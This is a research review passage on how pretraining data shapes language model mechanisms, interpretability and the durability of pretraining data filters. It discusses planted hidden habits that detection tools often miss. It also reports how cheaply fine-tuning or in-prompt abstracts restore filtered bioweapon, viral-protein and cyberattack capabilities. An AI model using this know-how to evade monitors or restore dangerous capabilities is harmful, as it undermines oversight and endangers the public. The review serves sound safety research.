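In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found that the activations of a model trained first on formal logic varied along fewer directions than those of an ordinary model. This difference lasted to the end of training, through about 100 billion tokens. The first phase used 2.5 billion tokens of logic, such as deriving Q from "P" and "P implies Q". The 254-million-parameter model also finished with 1.0% lower perplexity than the ordinary one.

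The pre-pretrained model was also easier to compress. Setting 40% of the weights to zero cut its average accuracy on 17 simple language tasks by 14%, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. With about a third of its weights removed, the pre-pretrained model still matched the complete ordinary model. The comparison may somewhat favor the pre-pretrained model, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80% accuracy. They also trained only one model of each kind for the full length. Having fewer directions of variation is a real internal difference, but measuring it doesn't identify a circuit or show what the model computes differently.

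Sometimes researchers strengthen the mechanism they targeted, but the model relies on it less. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted snippets made of a sequence of 20 random tokens repeated once. At the start of training, half of the natural texts had a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute for all models of the same size.

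The snippets reliably increased the activity of induction heads but didn't consistently improve learning from examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks of this kind. Disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt the models trained only on natural text most, which suggests that the snippets had spread the same function over more heads.

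This is evidence that the final arrangement was different, but the difference didn't help. It also makes the results of Chen, Luo and Pan, whose synthetic data raised induction scores, harder to interpret, because a higher score doesn't show that a model depends more on the head.

### Separating two behaviours so that one can change

Developers often want to change one behaviour and leave another alone. For example, they may want a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. This could be difficult if both behaviours use the same circuit. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of pretraining data can keep two behaviours apart.

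The models were two-layer transformers trained on two copying tasks. Each prompt had four strings of five symbols with their answers, followed by a fifth string without an answer. Within a prompt, the answer was either always the string's first symbol (copy-first) or always its last (copy-last), and the model had to work out which from the examples. In the uneven order, 90% of the prompts at the start of training were copy-last, and this share fell gradually to 50%. In the balanced order, the share was 50% throughout.

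All 100 models trained in the uneven order learned both tasks, while only 22 of the 100 balanced models did. Many of the other 78 seem to have memorised the training prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had learned both tasks to give a special refusal symbol on one of them, with a tenth of the fine-tuning data showing the other task done as normal. The balanced models often refused the wrong task, especially early in fine-tuning, while the uneven models rarely did.

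To find out why, the researchers disabled the attention heads in the second layer of the pretrained models by replacing their output with its average.

| Accuracy with second-layer attention disabled | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced order | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Uneven order | 2.1% | 99.1% |

In the balanced models, both tasks needed these heads. In the uneven models, only copy-first needed them, and copy-last relied mainly on the second layer's feed-forward block. The researchers checked this by activation patching. They ran the model on prompts whose examples pointed to the wrong task, and replaced one component's activations with those from the correct prompt. In the balanced models, replacing a single input to second-layer attention recovered both tasks. In the uneven models, replacing that input mainly recovered copy-first, and replacing the feed-forward block's activations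 mainly recovered copy-last.

After fine-tuning, refusal depended on the same components as the original tasks, which explains why it spread from one task to the other when both used the same pathway. This study gives the clearest evidence of a different final mechanism among those on early data and ordering here, because the researchers intervened on the components and linked them to a difference in behaviour.

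In a second experiment, they trained small models on short profiles, some of which broke rules such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". The share of profiles that broke a rule rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining for some models (uneven) and stayed at 40% for others (balanced). They then fine-tuned all the models on rule-following profiles only. Both kinds rarely broke the rules in freely generated text. But when a prompt targeted a particular rule, the balanced models gave more probability to answers that broke it, so an evaluator who only sampled ordinary text would have missed the difference. Disabling first-layer attention to the word that triggered the rule did more damage in the uneven models, which suggests that rule-following was more concentrated there.

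The behaviours in this study were harmless. Refusal was a single symbol on a copying task, and "aligned" meant only that a profile followed the rules. Neither this study nor the others on early data examined a safety-relevant mechanism, such as one for deception or for refusing dangerous requests, in a language model trained on natural text. The experiments on when to introduce safety data, covered in a later section, measure behaviour rather than mechanisms.

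Bruijns and colleagues also changed the mix gradually throughout pretraining and began fine-tuning right afterwards. They didn't test whether the separate circuits would survive a long period of balanced training.

It may also be harder to separate behaviours this way in a large model. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquire skills in a stable order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that Pythia models went through the same broad phases whether their data came in random order or in one of three linguistic orders. The data order changed how long a model spent in each phase, and it affected training stability less in larger models. Developers may therefore need a strong imbalance in the data to make a large model learn two behaviours at different times, and nobody has shown that this would give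 the behaviours separate circuits.

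## Does the choice of data make a model easier to interpret?

The uneven data order in Bruijns and colleagues' experiment had the side effect of letting the researchers disable one copying task and leave the other almost intact, because the two tasks relied on different components. A developer might choose data solely to make a model's workings easier to study.

A model is easier to interpret if researchers can more easily read concepts from its activations or explain the computation that produces its answers. Nearly all the evidence on training data is about reading concepts.

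### Frequent facts and linear maps

When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many nonlinear layers lie between the name and the answer. For some kinds of fact, though, a single linear map does nearly the same job as all those layers:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here, s is the activation vector at the end of the subject's name in a middle layer, and o is the final vector, from which the model predicts the answer. Researchers estimate W and b from a few examples by measuring how small changes in s change o. The same W and b must then predict o from s for other musicians.

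In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated why such maps work for some relations and not others. They studied 24 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, in two OLMo models and in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training data. They then used each map to edit a subject's activations to make the model give a different subject's answer (for instance, that Miles Davis plays the guitar), and recorded how often the edit worked.

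The success rate of these edits correlated strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together (r = 0.82), and less with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) appeared on their own. On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time once each of a relation's pairs had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the OLMo models, where the team could test saved checkpoints, it didn't matter when in training a relation passed its model's threshold. Some very common relations already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the training run.

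A model can also recall a fact without a good linear map for it. With five examples in the prompt, the 7B model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model must retrieve these facts some other way, and a researcher who looked only for linear maps would miss much of what it can recall.

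Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the maps to estimate what was in a corpus. They trained a regression on measurements from OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimate of how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's corpus was within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. This could help outsiders study models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data. But individual estimates can be badly wrong. The regression estimated that "Boötes", the constellation that contains Arcturus, appeared 974,550 times, when the true number was 2,817. Estimates of how often a subject and an answer appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

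These results are all correlational. Because of the cost, the team did not train a model on a corpus with altered frequencies, and they say they can't draw causal conclusions. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to approximate.

A follow-up on Olmo 3 7B suggests one such difference. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured how prominent each answer already was in the model's activations for the subject's name, using only the neutral prompt "… is known for". Across 28 relations, this prominence correlated at 0.74 with how often the linear map reproduced the model's answer, while co-occurrence in the corpus correlated at only 0.46. The lower figure doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the two papers measured linearity and counted co-occurrences differently. The explanations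 are also compatible, since frequent co-occurrence may be what makes an answer prominent.

The follow-up also shows how fragile these measurements can be. Two relations with years as answers initially got perfect scores because the tokenizer split off the space before the year, and both the model and the map correctly predicted that space. Leaving this error in would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

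### Varied wording

A controlled pretraining experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) suggests that the way a text presents a fact matters to whether a linear representation forms. Merullo and colleagues later speculated that it has little effect. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the basic corpus, each person had one biography, with six facts always in the same order. Other corpora had several differently worded biographies per person, shuffled the sentences, or repeated the full name in place of "he" or "she".

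The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. Models trained on the basic corpus could recite the biographies but could answer almost none of the test questions, whatever the model size or fine-tuning settings. Varying the wording of the biographies and shuffling their sentences raised accuracy substantially.

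In models trained on varied text, a nearly linear probe could read a person's facts from the activations at their name, while in models trained on the basic corpus, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. A likely reason is that the basic corpus gives the facts in a fixed order, so the model can use all the preceding text to predict the next one. When any fact may come straight after the name, the model has to predict it from the name alone.

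This is the best causal evidence that pretraining data can make knowledge easier to read, though it comes from small models and invented people. The approach may also be practical, since developers already rewrite some of their training text. They may not need to rewrite every document, because when only some of the invented people had varied biographies, the models also became better at answering questions about the rest.

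Knowledge that is easier for researchers to read may also be easier for later training to build on. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each answer to a known relation an arbitrary label. For example, every place in Europe might get the label "crab". They fine-tuned models on some of the places, including Paris, and tested whether the models gave the right label to others, such as Munich. Across 70 relations and 11 models, the better a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning, the better the model generalized the new labels, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. The correlations stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, its size and the frequency of its subjects, so the link isn't just a result of facts being common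 or known to the model. This suggests a risk when the knowledge is dangerous, because data that makes it easier to monitor may also make it easier for later training to build on.

### Why correlated features cluster

Frequency affects how well a model represents a fact, but the arrangement of features also depends on which features appear together. For example, suppose a very small network has a layer with one dimension, which must record which of two words a text contains. Each word has a number, and the layer stores the sum of the numbers for the words present. To read a word back, the network multiplies this sum by the word's number and sets any negative result to zero. The correct reading is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't.

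| Words in the text | Readings if the numbers are 1 and −1 | Readings if both numbers are 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| First word only | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both words | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Opposite numbers fail only when both words are present, so they suit words that rarely appear together, such as "December" and "goalkeeper". Equal numbers suit words that usually appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", because they are right when both words are present and wrong when only one is. When both are present, half of each reading comes from the other word. The squares of equal numbers also add up to 1 instead of 2, so weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours them.

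Cycles form in a similar way. January appears more often with December and February than with August. If the twelve months sit around a circle in two dimensions, each month strengthens the readings of its neighbours and weakens those of the months opposite. When a text mentions every month, their effects on the reading for a word like "Christmas" almost cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly detect that word.

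In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. When the networks compressed the lists to 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear with. Earlier accounts of superposition mostly assumed that features are uncorrelated, in which case their overlap is only noise for the network to filter out.

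This kind of geometry makes a model easier to interpret in some ways. Related concepts lie together, so a researcher who has found one knows roughly where to look for the others. Simple tools can also work well. For example, a linear decoder recovered the month features almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

But a single direction becomes harder to interpret. The networks reconstructed "Beatles" fairly well from real passages and hardly at all when it was the only word in the input, so most of the signal came from the words around it. Similarly, a probe for deception might partly respond to subjects that often accompany deception in the corpus, and steering along its direction might change how the model handles those subjects too. This seems the more important effect for safety monitoring, since a monitor has to distinguish a harmful concept from the subjects that often appear with it. A later section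 covers whether toxic text in the corpus makes toxicity less entangled with other features.

Removing the sentences that link two concepts may not separate them in a model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence that mentioned two months and still found the months arranged in a circle, at least in word-embedding models of moderate size, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence. Their explanation is that many other words also vary with the time of year, and their co-occurrence with the months preserves the order. A developer who wanted to separate two features would probably have to change much more of the corpus than the passages where both appear.

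Both studies concern models far simpler than a transformer, although Karkada and colleagues' predictions also match the shapes seen in large language models. Not all such structure comes from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data with no correlation between cities. The network still formed a map, because coordinates were useful for the task.

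### The same habit from different training data

Researchers can't easily tell from geometry alone whether a harmful behaviour would be easier to find in one model than in another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have some behaviour so that they can check whether their tools detect it. The team trained the same behaviours into models using different data and training methods, then compared how easily they could be found with four tools.

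They used three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of military matters. They planted each one in seven ways. Six of these gave an already finished model further training, on one of three kinds of data:

- documents that mention or imply the habit;
- example conversations that display it;
- pairs of answers in which the preferred answer displays it.

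They tried each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. For the seventh method, which they call integrated, they altered part of the preference data in OLMo's original post-training and reran that stage. This was closer to how a habit might arise by accident.

A model that shows a habit more often is easier to catch, so the team adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until every version of a model showed its habit about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all versions had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. Any remaining difference should therefore come mostly from how the habit is stored. The team also checked that a language model reading ordinary outputs could rarely guess the habit, and set aside a group of submarine models whose outputs revealed it. The final set had 61 models, all with about a billion parameters.

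Two of the tools, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into words. The third, steering, adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations, in the hope that the habit will show up in unrelated text. The fourth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For steering and the oracle, a separate language model that hadn't been told the habit was asked to identify it from the results.

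How easily the tools found a habit varied widely with the training method, and no method was consistently the easiest to read. The integrated models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering. The team also trained "students" on the outputs of models with a habit, always starting from a different base model. On average, oracles identified the habit less often in students than in directly trained models overall, but more often than in the integrated ones. The table gives the average share of oracle tests that identified the habit.

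| Models | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models only | 10.8% |
| Students of directly trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models given further training on preference pairs | 6.0% |

One possible explanation is that the further training uses stylistically unnatural text, which leaves its own trace in the activations. By contrast, a student is trained on the habit only as it appears in its teacher's normal style of answering. If so, the tools partly detect the unnatural text rather than the habit, and their successes on model organisms overstate how well they would find a behaviour that arose naturally.

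The source of the data mattered too. The team trained another set of models for the submarine habit, this time on synthetic data, and again matched the strength of the behaviour. These models were generally harder to interpret than those trained on data from existing sources, at least with the logit lens and steering. This comparison covers only one habit, though, and the team hasn't identified which property of the data is responsible. Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the habit harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

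Randomness in training probably doesn't explain these differences. Reordering the data twice for the cake models barely changed most of the scores, although that habit was hard to detect with the tools in any case. The base model did matter, because the ranking of training methods sometimes changed when the team replaced OLMo with Gemma.

The experiment shows that models with the same behaviour can differ in how easy they are to interpret, and that the training data is one cause. But it involved only post-training, small models and harmless habits. Szablewski and colleagues expect, but haven't tested, that habits from earlier stages of training would be harder to detect because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learned. The strongest results also required comparison with the original model, and a developer would have no such model for a habit that formed during pretraining.

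### Reading a concept without explaining the computation

Even when a tool identifies the habit correctly, it doesn't show how the model produces it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that a feature is present in the activations, and a successful probe supports little more than this. The highest is that the feature explains the network's computation, and supporting this claim requires researchers to intervene on the feature and measure the change in behaviour.

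Merullo and colleagues' edits go further than a probe because they change the model's answer. But a linear map that stands in for many layers doesn't show which attention heads or feed-forward blocks produce that answer. Prieto and colleagues came closer to an explanation with their city network. When they kept only the directions that encode coordinates and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 22%, so the network was using the coordinates that the probe had found.

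Truth is a more safety-relevant example. Researchers can often separate true from false statements with a linear probe, which might help detect when a model says something it has learned is false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that the direction such a probe finds forms because false statements tend to appear together. In a set of news articles, they found that two statements from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises the first false statement can therefore better predict what comes next.

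Researchers trained a small transformer on pairs of facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. In each pair, either both answers were correct or both were random. The model first memorised the facts and only later developed a linear separation between true and false.

Because the model was so simple, the researchers could also work out the computation:

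1. The model recalls the usual answer for the first subject and compares it with the answer in the text.
2. If the two match, parts of the activation vector cancel and the vector becomes shorter.
3. A normalisation step rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges what is left of a short one. The model then predicts the second answer with more confidence.

This model represents whether a statement matches the most common answer in its training data, so a popular myth would presumably count as true. A safety team that had only a probe could easily miss this, because the probe's results would suggest that the model represents truth.

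The experiment also suggests that very clean data might make a concept harder to read. When every training example was true and the model could learn where to attend, it learned to ignore the earlier statement and couldn't handle false statements. It is unknown whether filtering falsehoods from a real corpus would have a similar effect.

### Few pretraining experiments measure interpretability

Researchers who compare pretraining corpora usually measure loss or benchmark scores. Very few pretraining experiments measure how easy the resulting model is to interpret, and Allen-Zhu and Li's comes closest. *LMEnt* (2025) describes how pretraining shapes a model's representations of knowledge as a fundamental but underexplored question. It provides a pretraining corpus in which every mention of people, places and other entities is marked, and models trained on that corpus. This should make it easier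 to trace a representation to the text behind it.

The largest attempt to build an interpretable model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, which might describe a passage's subject, for example. They also added a layer that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts, plus a remainder. The model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller versions, the company's own measures of interpretability improved as computing increased.

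But the labels, the architecture and the training objective all changed together, so how much the data contributed is unknown. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to train the same architecture on different corpora, match the models' behaviour as Szablewski and colleagues did, and compare how well they could predict the effects of interventions on each model. A higher score on a standard interpretability measure might not show that a model is easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

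## Does filtering out dangerous text remove the capability?

Some knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, is dangerous in a model even if researchers can easily read it there. Developers mostly deal with it after pretraining, either by training the model to refuse certain questions or by trying *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. Neither works reliably for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, because anyone can fine-tune such a model and undo the safeguard. Filtering the pretraining corpus is meant to prevent the model from learning the knowledge at all.

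### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A model that fails a test on dangerous biology may never have learned the facts, or it may have learned them but suppress them. A small change to a network can be enough to suppress what it has learned. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a small network in which a useful signal stays just below the threshold for reaching the output. Restoring a single parameter partly exposes the signal.

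Later fine-tuning should affect missing and suppressed knowledge differently.

| Fine-tuning data | If the model suppresses the facts | If it never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | The facts may return | Nothing returns |
| Half of the facts | The other half may return too | The other half stays missing |
| All of the facts | They return quickly | The model has to learn them from scratch |

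Suppose unlearning hides the birthplaces of 100 people, and an attacker fine-tunes the model on 50 of them. If the other 50 birthplaces come back as well, they must have been in the model all along, because the fine-tuning data didn't contain them. Deeb and Roger recovered supposedly unlearned facts this way, as Kaleem (2026) recounts in *Compared to What?*

Most of the evidence on filtering concerns the last row. Researchers measure how many steps, tokens or dollars it takes to restore a model's performance. This measure is useful, but it is an imperfect test of whether knowledge is absent, because a model that knows general biology will probably learn virology faster than one that doesn't, even if neither has seen a virology paper. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also reports that relearning speed can change while a model's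 outputs stay the same.

### Filtering out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on unfiltered data, and others on data filtered in three steps to remove text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge.

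1. A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects.
2. Software searched every document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier, trained to tell the unwanted papers from ordinary biology and other text, reviewed the rest and decided which to remove.

The strong version of the filter removed every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. The weak version used the classifier only for the midtraining data. The classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

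Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about chance when the model had to complete a question with the right answer instead of picking a letter. Results on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. But circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they relate to the unwanted subject, did about as well before any tampering.

The difference appeared when researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the unwanted text. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one, according to EleutherAI's account of *Deep Ignorance*.

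Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. The text had nothing to do with biological threats, so the model must have kept the knowledge. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores, which matches the first row of the table. This is better evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge than the amount of training they need to relearn it, because the Wikipedia text could not have taught them the missing facts.

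The filtered models improved when the researchers fine-tuned them on the unwanted papers. The results therefore don't support a claim as strong as Casper's, in a University of Oxford announcement, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

The filtered models could also use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of unwanted papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. They lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and answer questions about it. An attacker who gives such a model a search tool may therefore not need to retrain it.

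Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

Anthropic's experiment gives weaker evidence. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The drop is a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was only 8.7 percentage points. The filter caused no significant drop on their tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

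The experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. The team compared several classifiers on documents written by language models, and a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on the weapons questions. They suspect that the synthetic test documents differed too much from real web pages.

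### Filtering out tokens

An otherwise harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph. A document filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the harmless text along with it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead. Its models were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so it tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

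To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

1. One language model described what each of the autoencoder's features responded to, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had about 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). Requiring two helped to exclude tokens that were only loosely related to medicine.
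3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

The last step makes it possible to label all of "insert the catheter" as medical, rather than just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled only a sample this way and used it to train a classifier that needs much less. The sparse autoencoder helped but was not essential. Token classifiers worked almost as well when trained on labels for whole sentences or documents.

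They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. *Loss masking* lets the model read these tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering documents. The researchers varied how much text each filter removed and trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. When both methods worsened predictions of medical text equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less.

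Token removal and document filtering both became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the practical difference between the two kinds of filtering. Token filtering directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words, and the loss on medical text mostly measures how well it predicts them. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. But the token-filtered models were worse at answering open-ended health questions, so the advantage of token filtering isn't only due to how it was measured.

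Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text it took to match the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed this many times more tokens than with RMU:

| Filtering method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times |
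| Tokens, with loss masking | 3 times |
| Tokens, with removal | 13 times |

Document filtering was therefore only slightly more durable than unlearning here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as durable as circuit breaking. The two experiments differ in subject, filter, unlearning method and model size, so their results probably differ for more than one reason.

Neither loss masking nor removal trains the model to predict medical words, but with loss masking the model still processes them as input. The fourfold difference in the training needed to relearn medicine suggests that this exposure was enough for the model to form representations that made later learning easier. The researchers had anticipated this possibility, but they didn't compare the models' internals to confirm it.

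These results depend on an accurate classifier. When the researchers flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text.

*DETER* (2026) points out that a filter only estimates which data teach a subject, so a model may still learn some of it from the text that remains. A later section covers a case in which filtering fine-tuning data failed to stop a trait from spreading. *DETER* also found that, in models with up to a billion parameters, suppressing the unwanted knowledge during pretraining gave more resistance to tampering than filtering alone.

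### Restoring a protein model for 80 dollars

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) tested filtering on models that fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up proteins, instead of predicting words. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, and in the strictest version also similar proteins from other organisms.

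The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, the effect grew with model size. To test how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, the researchers also correlated its predictions with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised this correlation as follows.

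| | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered models | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Filtered models | +0.071 | +0.231 |

However, the damage varied across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's losses in predicting viral proteins. Some other families showed almost no decline on the mutation test.

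The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even the largest model took only 12 to 20 hours to restore on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and this cost 47 to 79 dollars. The restored models also responded to further training almost exactly as the unfiltered ones did.

Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, also improved its predictions for viral mutations enough to close 63% of the original gap. This complicates the first row of the table, because the model could have become better at the task in general and applied that skill to viruses without any hidden knowledge of them. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a clean test of suppression only if the text can't teach the missing ability indirectly.

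### Why the results seem to conflict

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues describe it as not durable. Much of the disagreement disappears when the attacks are measured in dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars in computing. It took many more steps than the few dozen or few hundred that undo most post-training safeguards, but it was still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more.

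An attacker's larger cost may be collecting the data, although viral protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker can download the ones the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that experts had already collected for the WMDP benchmarks, which cost over 200,000 dollars to create. They estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to find than their harmless substitute. Filtering should therefore protect best when the removed text is scarce or secret. But nobody knows how good an attacker's data must be, and less expertly chosen data might still recover much of the capability.

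The experiments also tested different abilities. The protein models had to predict sequences similar to those in the fine-tuning data. In *Deep Ignorance*, the models had to answer exam questions about facts from scientific papers, and even fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of such papers didn't fully close the gap. Learning the statistical patterns of a virus family may be easier than learning many separate facts well enough to answer questions about them.

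The disagreement about scale is more real. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to restore the capability, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. One possible reason is that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount of data. If the protein result holds, restoring the capability in a much larger model could take a lot of fine-tuning. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, so even the trend within their own study is uncertain.

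### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers have also filtered the training data of large open-weight models. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to its nearly 3-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Moonshot had removed text and tasks related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reported in The Next Web that a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%.

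The cuts thus prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the security data from midtraining and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But the new model builds on K3 and could have inherited knowledge of hacking from K3's original pretraining, so this was not a test of filtering a whole pretraining corpus.

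The ability to hack programs may also be hard to filter out. In Moonshot's test, a model receives a program's source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training data, and many of the skills they teach, such as tracing how data moves through a program, also help a model find flaws. The test resembles the open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models did well because the prompt contained the facts they were missing. Removing explicit hacking instructions may accomplish little if the model can work out the attack from the code.

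Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how much of the missing 9.5 points fine-tuning would restore. The company says it wanted to avoid extending what open models can do in cyberattacks, which is a more modest aim than removing the capability.

### Evidence from inside the models

The amount of training a model needs to relearn a capability and its test scores both measure behaviour. Before relying on the model's internals instead, researchers need to know which tests can distinguish a missing capability from a suppressed one.

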